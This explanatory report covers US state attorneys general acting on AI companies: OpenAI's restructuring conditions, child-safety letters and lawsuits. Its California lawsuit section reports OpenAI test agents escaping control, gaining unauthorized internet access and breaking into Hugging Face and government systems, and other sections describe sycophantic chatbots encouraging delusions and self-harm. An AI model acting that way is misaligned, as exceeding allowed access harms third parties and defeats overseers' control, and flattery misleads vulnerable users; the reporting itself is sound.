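# US state attorneys general on AI: OpenAI's restructuring, child safety and federal preemption

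## What a state attorney general can do about an AI company

A state attorney general is a US state's chief legal officer, who represents the state in court, advises its agencies and legislature, and enforces its consumer-protection and charity laws, among others. In the past few years, attorneys general have become some of the most active American officials in dealing with AI companies. In October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware set conditions on the restructuring of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Dozens have signed letters to chatbot companies about harm to children, and some have sued. Attorneys general of both parties have also fought proposals in Washington for preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, because it would stop them from enforcing their states' AI laws.

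State attorneys general mostly regulate AI companies with powers that are much older than AI. Those powers are why OpenAI had to negotiate with two of them over its corporate structure, while Google and Meta did not.

### The office and its holders

The 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories each have an attorney general, 56 in all. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, according to the National Association of Attorneys General, the officials' nonpartisan forum. The governor appoints the attorney general in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming, the legislature chooses one by secret ballot in Maine, and the state supreme court appoints one in Tennessee. Elected attorneys general serve four-year terms, except in Vermont, where the term is two years, according to *AG 101*, a guide from the government-relations firm MultiState.

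Most state attorneys general are openly partisan because they run for the job as party nominees, and each party has its own national association of attorneys general. Many also want another job afterwards. *Does Method Matter?* (2025), an article in the Albany Government Law Review, concludes that elected attorneys general are more likely to run for higher office, though the pattern varies by state. A famous technology company is a useful opponent for an attorney general with a statewide campaign ahead. That doesn't make any particular case a bad one, but it is a reason to read the press releases carefully.

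State attorneys general often act together, sometimes within one party and sometimes across both. MultiState's *State Attorneys General Are More Influential Than Ever* (2024) counted 27 Republican and 22 Democratic attorneys general in July 2024, so a letter from forty states needed signers from both parties. States can share staff and evidence in a joint investigation, but each attorney general still enforces their own state's law.

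Five officials matter most to the events that follow:

- Rob Bonta, a Democrat, is attorney general of California. He negotiated with OpenAI over its restructuring and sued the company in November 2026. He had won a second term that same month against Michael Gates, a Republican, with 63.6% of the vote in the early count in the Daily Bruin's *Rob Bonta wins another term as California attorney general* (2026).
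- Kathy Jennings, a Democrat, is attorney general of Delaware and ran the other review of OpenAI's plans. She won her party's nomination for another term in September 2026, as Bouthier (2026), in *Jennings easily wins Democratic primary for Attorney General*, reported. In November Democrats took every statewide office on the ballot, according to Baker (2026), in *Democrats sweep statewide elected seats; Republicans search for answers*.
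- Jeff Jackson, a Democrat, of North Carolina started a bipartisan AI task force in 2025 with his Utah counterpart. He won a four-year term in 2024 and did not face voters in 2026.
- Derek Brown, a Republican, of Utah is the other founder of that task force. He is on the same electoral calendar as Jackson.
- Ken Paxton, a Republican, of Texas investigated chatbot companies over children's safety. He gave up the office to run for the US Senate and lost to James Talarico, a defeat described by Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton's Teflon-esque run ends in loss to James Talarico*. His elected successor, Nathan Johnson, will be the first Democrat to run the agency in almost 30 years, according to Klibanoff (2026), in *Nathan Johnson wins Texas attorney general's office in big upset*.

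### Three powers

Charity supervision is the least familiar of an attorney general's powers, but it mattered a great deal for OpenAI. State law gives the attorney general the job of overseeing a charity's directors because a charity has no shareholders who could sue them for misusing money, and the people it serves are usually too many and too scattered to go to court. An attorney general who thinks a charity is about to abandon its purpose, or transfer its assets for less than they are worth, can ask a court to intervene.

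In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's founders incorporated it there as a nonprofit in 2015, with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of work, benefits everyone. Attorney General Jennings therefore represented "all of humanity" as OpenAI's beneficiaries, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

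California's attorney general has authority over the same nonprofit under the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which gives the office primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, holding them to their founding documents and protecting their assets. The Act also covers nonprofits incorporated in other states if they do business or hold assets in California, so OpenAI's nonprofit, which is incorporated in Delaware, is subject to supervision by both states. The agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI cites these provisions as the source of Bonta's authority.

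This power applies only where there is a charity. No nonprofit controls Google, Meta or Microsoft, so no attorney general can review their corporate structure on these grounds.

Consumer-protection law reaches much further, because it covers nearly any company that sells to the public. Every state has a law against unfair or deceptive acts or practices, known as a UDAP law. The law firm Orrick predicted in *State Attorneys General on Applying Existing State Laws to AI* (2025) that attorneys general would use these laws to fill the gap as the Trump administration rolled back its predecessor's AI rules. Orrick also noted that state legislatures were passing new AI laws and often authorizing attorneys general to enforce them.

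Shortly before, on January 13, 2025, Bonta had issued two legal advisories, one for businesses in general and one for health-care companies. McDermott Will & Schulte's *California AG Issues Two AI Legal Advisories* (2025) describes them as identifying existing California laws that apply to AI. Such an advisory creates no new duty and carries no penalty. The attorney general uses it to explain how the office interprets current law, and a company that ignores it will find it harder to claim later that the interpretation came as a surprise.

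Most of these laws forbid an act or a result, regardless of the tool a company uses. A lender that turns applicants away because of their race breaks anti-discrimination law whether a clerk or a model made the decision. A firm that overstates an AI product's accuracy in its advertising violates California's existing ban on false claims about products. Bonta also drew attention to new AI laws that had taken effect on January 1. "The fifth-largest economy in the world is not the wild west," he said in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Law's *California Attorney General Warns Businesses on AI Compliance* (2025).

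The reach of this reasoning is less certain. Lawyers at McDermott Will & Schulte saw a willingness to "push the limits" of existing law in the advisories, and an attorney general's interpretation does not bind a judge. Consumer-protection law also works mostly after the fact. An attorney general has to identify a misleading statement or unfair practice behind the harm, and then prove it. General consumer law does not let attorneys general license AI models or order safety tests before release.

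The remaining power is to speak for the state to Congress. The National Association of Attorneys General lists legislative advocacy among the office's common functions, and in practice this mostly means letters. In an early letter on AI and child sexual abuse material, attorneys general from states ranging from Alabama and Missouri to California and Massachusetts urged Congress to set up a commission on how AI can be used to exploit children. They also asked it to extend existing restrictions explicitly to AI-generated material, as the Missouri Attorney General's *Attorney General Bailey Urges Congress to Study the Risk of Artificial Intelligence* recounts. Congress doesn't have to reply, but it can take state powers away, so the attorneys general have spent much of their effort in Washington on preemption.

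### From a letter to a lawsuit

The mildest tool is a letter to the company. It is not legally binding, but it usually mentions a law that the company may be breaking. In February 2024, for instance, the Montana Department of Justice (2024) wrote to Google about its Gemini system. The department first stated the attorney general's authority to enforce Montana's consumer-protection and human-rights statutes, then suggested that Google's conduct appeared to fall under them.

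A civil investigative demand is stronger. It orders a company to hand over documents or answer questions, and an attorney general can issue one before filing any lawsuit. A subpoena can serve the same purpose. The company may contest the order, but if it just refuses to comply, the attorney general can ask a judge to enforce it. On June 12, 2026, a coalition of attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026), the coalition sought documents on advertising, how OpenAI keeps users engaged, health data, minors and older people, and sycophancy, which is a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with its user at the expense of truth or safety.

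An attorney general can also negotiate an agreement in which the company accepts obligations that the attorney general might have struggled to win in court, and gets some certainty in return. In the October 2025 agreement with OpenAI, Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, subject to conditions. The parties gave the San Francisco Superior Court jurisdiction over disputes, and neither can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

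An attorney general's strongest tool is a lawsuit, in which they can seek penalties and a court order that changes how the company behaves. Lawsuits are also slow and expensive, and the state can lose. On October 14, 2026, the Republican attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska and West Virginia appeared together at the Iowa Capitol to announce cases against OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on children. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reported that each planned to sue in their own state's courts under that state's consumer-fraud act.

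The weaker tools depend on the stronger ones. A company answers a letter partly because a subpoena could follow, and it signs an agreement partly because the alternative is going to court. If the company doubts that the attorney general could win in court, a letter puts much less legal pressure on it.

### Missouri's letters about Donald Trump

A small episode from 2025 shows both how far consumer-protection law reaches and how an official can misuse it. In July, Andrew Bailey, the Republican attorney general of Missouri, sent letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after a conservative advocacy group asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Three had put Donald Trump last, and one had declined to answer.

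Bailey's office, which was complaining about factual accuracy, contradicted itself on which three chatbots had ranked Trump last. Its letter to Microsoft included Copilot (Missouri Attorney General, 2025), but its press release, *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, names ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini.

The office put four requests to Microsoft:

- whether it had ever had a policy of designing its algorithms to disfavor people for their politics;
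- whether it had reason to believe that the algorithms did so in practice;
- all documents on suppressing or down-ranking any input "to produce a deliberately curated response";
- all documents on the rationale, training data, weighting or design behind the unfavorable ranking of Trump.

Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* observed that the third request alone could cover nearly everything a company has written about training a language model. Bailey made these broad requests using the mildest tool available. His press release called the letters a "formal demand", but in the letter to Microsoft he asked for "voluntary compliance" and told the company to get in touch if its answer would take more than 30 days.

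Bailey argued that the companies present their chatbots as neutral finders of fact, so if the answers are slanted, the companies have deceived Missourians who use the chatbots. The Missouri Merchandising Practices Act, the state's consumer-protection law, covers false advertising and misrepresentation. Bailey also warned that the companies might lose their federal "safe harbor" over biased answers, referring to Section 230, which shields online platforms from much of the liability for what their users post.

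Part of this theory is sound. A company that promised political neutrality while secretly tuning its chatbot against one politician might well be deceiving its customers, and only internal documents would reveal it. But Bailey had little evidence that this had happened. The letter to Microsoft quotes no advertisement or statement by the company promising neutrality. The supposed falsehood was also a matter of opinion. Brown (2025), in *Missouri Harasses AI Companies Over Chatbots Dissing Glorious Leader Trump*, argued that no ranking of presidents can be objectively correct, because rankings depend on the ranker's values. Brown thought the Section 230 argument failed too, because that protection depends on who created the content, not on whether the company is neutral.

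The more serious objection comes from the First Amendment, which bars the government from suppressing speech. Genevieve Lakier, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Platformer that Bailey's authority over consumer protection did not entitle him to threaten an investigation to change what companies' products say about Trump. The leading precedent is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), which concerned a New York financial regulator accused of pressing insurers to cut ties with the National Rifle Association. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the NRA had a plausible First Amendment claim, because officials may not coerce private companies to punish speech they dislike. Missouri had itself sued the Biden administration, accusing it of pressuring social media companies to remove posts. The Supreme Court rejected that case in 2024 because the plaintiffs lacked standing.

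Such a letter can harm a company even when the legal case behind it is weak. Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Platformer that winning in court is often not the aim. Embarrassing internal emails can be enough to shame a company into changing its policy, and a company that wants good relations with the party in power may give in without a fight. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft either declined to comment to Platformer or did not respond.

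Bailey left in September 2025 to become co-deputy director of the FBI, and Catherine Hanaway, also a Republican, succeeded him. There is no public sign that she pursued the matter, whether by subpoena, lawsuit or settlement. It is also not publicly known whether any of the four companies answered the letters or changed a chatbot because of them.

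## How California and Delaware set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring, and what followed

Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta had a stronger legal basis for acting on OpenAI than Missouri's attorney general did, because they both supervised the charity that controlled the company. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money, but capped what investors could earn and left the nonprofit's board in charge. By late 2024 the company wanted to turn this arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit would have received shares in the new company and spent its money on charitable work, but would no longer have controlled OpenAI.

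### Two reviews and a reversal

Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, after news of the plan broke. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, she hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company as an independent financial adviser. She wanted OpenAI's safety mission to take priority over profit, and she wanted the nonprofit to stay in control and get a fair deal in both money and access to OpenAI's technology. Bonta ran his own investigation and coordinated with her. His investigation lasted a year and a half and covered both the original plan and its replacement, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

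Two campaigns pressed the attorneys general to intervene. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California nonprofits, foundations and labor groups, focused mostly on the charity's assets and wanted Bonta to make sure their full value went to charitable work independent of the company. Not For Private Gain, whose open letter of April 2025 was signed by former OpenAI employees and legal scholars, among others, asked both attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control. A large enough payment might have satisfied the first demand but could not have satisfied the second, because the nonprofit's purpose concerned how artificial general intelligence (AGI) gets built, and it would have had little say in that after selling its control.

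In early May 2025 OpenAI gave up its plan to end nonprofit control. The for-profit arm would still become a PBC, but the nonprofit would control it. The Delaware Department of Justice credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Both offices have an obvious interest in taking credit, but OpenAI also cited its discussions with them when it announced the change.

OpenAI still wanted a more conventional structure for investors. In a May 15 letter to Bonta responding to its critics, it said that many potential investors had declined to invest because of how it was governed. The negotiations continued until October.

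### The October 2025 conditions

Jennings announced her Statement of No Objection on October 28, 2025, the day after Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding (MOU). These documents allowed the recapitalization to proceed, which created OpenAI Group PBC and set the ownership stakes in it. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The two states' conditions overlap heavily, and the details below come mainly from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

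**Control.** The Foundation owned about 26% of the PBC when the recapitalization closed, a stake that the other shareholders could outvote in an ordinary company. But the Foundation also holds a special class of stock, Class N, which gives it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its main assets, or issue most kinds of new shares that carry a vote on directors. The Foundation's board can choose to give up the Class N shares.

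On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, and the PBC's certificate of incorporation must include this rule. A director who voted to release a dangerous model to meet a revenue target would violate it. The motive would be difficult to prove, though, because the director could argue that early access to the model benefits humanity.

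The Safety and Security Committee is part of the Foundation's board. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC must give the committee an effective right of approval over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend all the board's meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. The attorneys general mostly preserved powers the committee already had. Its authority dates from a board resolution of September 2024, and the MOU describes the approval right as "consistent with current practice".

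OpenAI also agreed to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers, which Jennings and Bonta had raised in a letter the month before. The wording is too vague to determine what would count as a breach.

**Resources.** The PBC has to give the Foundation, free of charge, the staff, research, models and other support the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

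**Reporting.** Senior PBC staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least annually. The Foundation must also give Bonta 21 days' written notice before it consents to any of the following:

- a change of control of the PBC;
- a change to the PBC's mission;
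- a charter amendment that would remove or materially weaken the rights of the Class N shares;
- a move of either headquarters out of California.

The notice period gives Bonta three weeks to examine the proposal but does not let him veto it. If he thinks it is unlawful, he can go to court under his existing powers over charities. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense, and an incomplete notice does not count as filed.

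### What the MOU leaves out

The MOU sets no fine or automatic consequence for breaking a condition, though Bonta could go to court if OpenAI did so. His promise not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. A serious falsehood might therefore let him reopen the matter, but he would be challenging a transaction that had already closed.

The MOU also doesn't define "safety and security issues", although its strongest conditions apply only to those. A narrow definition would leave many decisions outside the committee's reach. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets the phrase. The contract behind the committee's approval right would help clarify this, but OpenAI only has to give it to the attorney general. The MOU also doesn't mention an initial public offering, which OpenAI is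 reportedly planning for 2027 or sooner. The Class N shares should keep the Foundation in control after a stock listing, but Not For Private Gain calls on the company to confirm this and that the committee's contractual rights would survive too.

The campaign called the restructuring "a major loss for the public", even though it counted 20 concessions and considered the mission-only rule for safety decisions the most important. Among other things, it objected to the removal of the cap on investors' profits, which had limited how much influence investors would have if OpenAI became exceptionally powerful. Bonta defended the restructuring by saying the concessions would ensure that charitable assets serve their intended purpose, that OpenAI prioritizes safety, and that it stays in California. Jennings said that OpenAI had committed to a structure that "requires primacy for safety and security".

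Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. The two attorneys general won a great deal compared with OpenAI's original plan, under which the nonprofit would have lost control altogether. Compared with the previous structure, the public lost the profit cap and got new promises about oversight in exchange. Neither attorney general sued to block the transaction, so it is impossible to know whether a judge would have preserved more of the old structure.

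### The first year under the conditions

The best evidence that the safety committee has an effect is Kolter's own testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay" of models. He added that the committee's requests for more information had delayed releases on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back when it used its authority. Court testimony deserves more weight than a company blog post, but the public doesn't know which models he meant, what worried the committee or how long the delays lasted. The committee existed before the recapitalization, so the delays may also predate it.

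The overlap between the two boards is a weak point in the structure. The Foundation is supposed to oversee the PBC, yet for most of the year Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. The MOU gave OpenAI a year to add a second, and the Foundation met that requirement on September 9, 2026, by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. In their *OpenAI Report Card*, campaigners judged that on this issue OpenAI had "met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control, but not the intent". They also called the appointment last-minute, which is a little harsh, since the deadline was still almost seven weeks away. Their stronger point is that only two of the Foundation's 11 directors have no second role at the company they oversee.

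The overlap between the two boards affects the other conditions too. If the Foundation and the PBC disagreed about resources, for example, the Foundation's board would make the final decision, but nine of its members also sit on the PBC's board. To address this conflict, the MOU provides for annual training on the directors' duties to each board, given by outside lawyers and the PBC's own compliance chief. Not For Private Gain noted that two directors who joined both boards during the year, David Vélez and Robin Vince, also run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

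The same assessment found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC, although it had hired people for grantmaking and general operations. It also had no chief executive. The safety committee consists of part-time board members, who would need considerable help to check the work of a company that trains new models continually. The Foundation may have undisclosed oversight staff, or may borrow staff from the PBC, as the MOU allows.

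OpenAI's safety policies have also changed in ways that the MOU does not control. The Preparedness Framework, its main policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025 and does not mention the committee's power to stop a release. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would update the framework. Not For Private Gain was more worried about a second document, which OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with European rules and with SB 53, a California law on advanced AI. OpenAI can face penalties under SB 53 for breaking the commitments in this document. The campaign considers it narrower and weaker than the Preparedness Framework. For instance, it applies largely to models that OpenAI deploys externally, while the framework also covers models used inside the company.

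Critics have emphasized that OpenAI's 2024 tax return dropped the word "safely" from its mission, which the 2023 return gave as building AI that "safely benefits humanity". The omission reflects badly on a charity that had just promised to put safety first, but it is weak evidence of a breach. The MOU protects the mission as stated in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not in its tax return. The rule on safety decisions also applies regardless of the tax return's wording.

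The PBC's first annual report on its mission could settle some of these questions. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain was still waiting for the report and asked OpenAI to disclose in it when the committee had intervened, what resources the committee had, and how directors handled their double role. It is unclear whether OpenAI has since published the report.

### California's lawsuit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally gained access to the internet without authorization and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The safety conditions were meant to make such events less likely. OpenAI has said that the Safety and Security Committee would oversee its investigation. It is not publicly known whether the committee had known about earlier problems with the company's testing.

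Bonta announced a formal investigation in September. On September 30 he served OpenAI with a subpoena (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It was separate from the one a coalition of states had served in June. On November 16 he sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation, the charity he supervises, in San Francisco Superior Court.

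One of the suit's two claims is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI told his investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If those figures are accurate, they are probably the state's best evidence that the company misled people, though Bonta would still have to show that OpenAI's public statements were deceptive when it made them.

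The other claim is public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anything connected to the internet. This may be harder to prove from the July incident alone, because the known damage was limited. Hugging Face said the intruders accessed five customer datasets and the incident affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. The complaint therefore also cites other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including some on foreign government databases with sensitive health information.

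Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. He also wants restitution, the surrender of any profits from the violations, and a civil penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The size of the penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If it counted only the 80 or so incidents, the two defendants together would owe about $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If it counted each misleading statement to each customer, the total could be much larger. The court order is likely to matter more than the penalty because it could change how OpenAI tests its models, which Bonta has no general power to dictate.

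OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, as Boone reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). This argument has some merit, since models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, according to Not For Private Gain, although the campaign considered OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. It works better against the charge of recklessness than against the charge of deception, because other labs' accidents do not affect whether OpenAI described its own safeguards truthfully.

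The two sides also disagree about how far OpenAI has cooperated. Pusateri said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and published detailed technical and independent reports. Bonta alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The MOU had already committed OpenAI to regular meetings with his office and to "timely information about its operations", but Bonta evidently did not think these had told him enough.

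Even so, neither of the suit's claims is for breach of the MOU, and the complaint's introduction does not mention it. Consumer law was the more practical choice. It provides for penalties, which the MOU does not, and Bonta can use it without first establishing what the safety committee knew or what the directors were thinking. The MOU does not bar the suit, because it preserves both sides' rights in other litigation.

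Bonta wrote in his newsletter the following weekend that "OpenAI put growth and speed ahead of safety" (quoted in The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). No later filings or rulings in the case appear to have been reported by early December 2026.

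## Letters, investigations and lawsuits over chatbots and children

Only the attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the charity that controls OpenAI. Other attorneys general have had to rely mainly on consumer-protection law, which they have used most often to address chatbots that talk to children about sex, violence or suicide. They began with letters in 2025, and by late 2026 several had filed lawsuits.

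### The August 2025 letter

In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its AI assistants to flirt with children. On August 25, 44 attorneys general responded with an open letter, published by the National Association of Attorneys General (2025). Two Democrats, Kwame Raoul of Illinois and Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, led the effort with two Republicans, Alan Wilson of South Carolina and Jonathan Skrmetti of Tennessee. Andrew Bailey of Missouri, who had sent letters about Donald Trump a month earlier, also signed.

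The attorneys general addressed the letter to the chief executives of 13 companies. Eight make general-purpose AI products: OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft, xAI, Apple and Perplexity AI. The other five, Replika, Luka, Nomi AI, Chai AI and Character Technologies, specialize in chatbots for companionship or role-play. Character Technologies makes Character.AI, an app in which users talk to invented characters.

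The main evidence was Meta's approval of assistants that "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. The attorneys general also cited two private lawsuits. One alleged that a highly sexualized chatbot had steered a teenager toward suicide, and the other that a Character.AI chatbot had suggested a teenager should kill his parents. Many signatories had written to Meta in May about chatbots with celebrity personas that exposed children to sexual content.

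The letter names no statute and sets no deadline. It tells companies to "err on the side of child safety, always" and warns that they will answer for knowingly harming children. The Tennessee Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States* (2025), was a little more specific, demanding company policies with guardrails against sexualizing children. Skrmetti also distinguished between an algorithm that goes astray and people who adopt guidelines permitting such behavior. The distinction matters in court because a written policy is much better evidence of what a company knew than a chatbot's strange answer.

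### Bonta and Jennings write to OpenAI

Rob Bonta and Kathy Jennings had signed the August letter, but they also had leverage their colleagues lacked, because OpenAI still needed them not to block its restructuring. On September 5, after meeting the company's lawyers in Wilmington, they wrote to its board about two recent cases, the suicide of a young Californian after long interactions with ChatGPT and a murder-suicide in Connecticut. "Whatever safeguards were in place did not work," they wrote, as quoted in WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*.

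Their legal argument rested on OpenAI's charitable mission. According to Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter* (2025), they told the board that OpenAI had to ensure its products did no harm before it could benefit humanity. Cryptopolitan reported that they asked for information about OpenAI's safety precautions and governance and expected immediate fixes where necessary. Press accounts mention no deadline, but the pending restructuring gave OpenAI a reason to answer quickly. Miller (2025) reported that the restructuring could be in jeopardy if the company did not make its tools safe.

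Later that month Bonta said he was encouraged by OpenAI's response. The company agreed that teenagers and adults should have different standards of privacy and freedom, and it was working on parental controls and software to predict a user's age, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). Bonta noted that the restructuring gave OpenAI an incentive to make changes.

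### The December letter and its legal theory

The third letter, dated December 9, 2025, was the most ambitious. Its first four signatories were Andrea Joy Campbell of Massachusetts, Matthew Platkin of New Jersey, Dave Sunday of Pennsylvania and John McCuskey of West Virginia, again two Democrats and two Republicans (Iowa Attorney General, 2025). It had 42 signatories in all, but the attorneys general of California and Texas did not sign, The American Bazaar noted. The letter went to the same 13 companies as the August letter, but this time it was addressed to their legal representatives.

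The letter was about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". It defines delusional outputs as any that are false or likely to mislead, including those in which a chatbot passes itself off as human. It cites the deaths of six people, only two of them minors, along with cases of domestic violence, poisoning and hospitalization for psychosis. In several of the incidents, a chatbot had encouraged a user's delusions or assured the user that they were sane.

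The letter describes chatbots that simulated sex with children, encouraged them to try drugs, and told one child to stop taking prescribed medication and hide this from their parents. It presents these as conversations that parents have publicly reported, but most of the footnotes lead to a single report by ParentsTogether Action, an advocacy group. The attorneys general added that many of their offices had received similar complaints.

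The legal theory starts with how companies train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers they prefer more likely. People often prefer to hear that they are right, so the model can learn to agree with them even when they are wrong. The letter cites research on this effect and OpenAI's own acknowledgment, in May 2025, that sycophancy can raise concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior. The companies therefore knew of the danger, the attorneys general argue, and by releasing such models anyway they may already be violating state laws that require them to:

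- warn users of a product's risks;
- avoid marketing defective products;
- refrain from unfair, deceptive or unconscionable practices;
- protect children's privacy online.

Some states have more specific laws. Maryland prohibits companies from encouraging children to act against their own best interests, and Vermont imposes a duty of care toward children on online businesses. The attorneys general also noted that in many states it is a crime to encourage someone to commit a crime or to coerce someone into suicide, and it is illegal to give mental health advice without a license. They suggested that developers could be accountable when a chatbot does these things.

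This last step is the weakest. Serious crimes usually require intent, so a prosecutor would have to show what people at the company knew and wanted, which is hard when nobody there wrote or read the conversation. The definition of a delusional output is also too broad to identify illegal conduct, since it covers every factual mistake a chatbot makes. The consumer-protection argument is stronger, particularly against a company that advertised its chatbot as safe despite having evidence to the contrary.

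The letter lists 16 safeguards, which fall roughly into four groups:

- **Before release:** test models for harmful sycophantic and delusional outputs, publish the results before launch, let outside researchers evaluate models and publish freely, and train the people whose ratings shape the model.
- **While people use the product:** keep a warning permanently on screen, adapt conversations to the user's age, prevent illegal outputs that encourage children toward grooming, drugs, violence, self-harm or secrecy from parents, and publish a protocol for when to alert parents, police or mental health professionals.
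- **After something goes wrong:** log incidents publicly, publish response times and complaint statistics, notify users who were exposed to harmful outputs, and recall a product if the company cannot stop them.
- **Inside the company:** separate decisions about safety from revenue, name the executives responsible and tie their performance reviews to safety, adopt policies against manipulative design, protect whistleblowers, report on training data that could cause bias or sycophancy, and submit to independent audits and child-safety assessments that regulators can review.

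The attorneys general asked the companies to commit to these changes by January 16, 2026. Many of the safeguards go well beyond what general consumer law requires, so a state could not, for example, sue a company merely for declining to publish its test results. But it could later use the letter as evidence that the company had been warned, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Others Receive Warning Letter from Dozens of State Attorneys General* also makes this point.

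### What the letters changed

Companies said little in public about the multistate letters. Meta declined to comment on the August letter but had recently introduced controls meant to stop its chatbots from discussing self-harm, suicide, disordered eating or inappropriate romance with teenagers, according to WHYY. The Reuters investigation had put pressure on Meta before the attorneys general wrote, so their letter can't be credited with much of this change. Replika sent a comment to the technology site 404 Media, which added it to *44 attorneys general to AI chatbot companies* (2025). No public record appears to show which companies, if any, agreed to the 16 safeguards by the January deadline.

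The largest change at any of these companies was Character.AI's decision in 2025 to stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* (Giella, 2026) quotes a company statement calling the steps "more conservative than our peers". But families had been suing Character.AI since 2024, and Texas had already opened an investigation. The lawsuits and the investigation probably influenced the decision more than a letter to 13 recipients that demanded no such restriction.

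It is also hard to tell whether the September letter led OpenAI to introduce parental controls, because the parents of the 16-year-old Californian had sued the company in August, less than two weeks before Bonta and Jennings wrote. The letter's clearest result is the vague promise about teenagers in the October MOU.

In September 2025, Bonta backed AB 1064, a California bill to keep children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of harms such as encouraging self-harm. The bill would have let him seek up to $25,000 per violation, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Other states did pass laws on children's use of chatbots, so a company that changed its product in 2026 may have been complying with a statute. Some companies were also preparing for possible investigations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*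 (2026).

### Texas and Kentucky pursue Character.AI

Ken Paxton of Texas had started earlier than most. In December 2024 he opened investigations of Character.AI and other platforms, including Reddit, Instagram and Discord, under the state's privacy and child-safety laws, according to the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Launches Investigations*. In August 2025 he began another, into Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, Meta's tool for making custom chatbots. His office said chatbots had impersonated licensed mental health professionals, made up qualifications and claimed to offer private counseling, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI chatbot scrutiny intensifies* (2025). In a press release from his office, Paxton argued that users were getting generic responses "disguised as therapeutic advice".

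This was a promising consumer-protection case because a false claim to hold a license is easier to prove than emotional manipulation. But neither investigation appears to have led to a public settlement, lawsuit or finding against Character.AI or Meta AI Studio by early December 2026.

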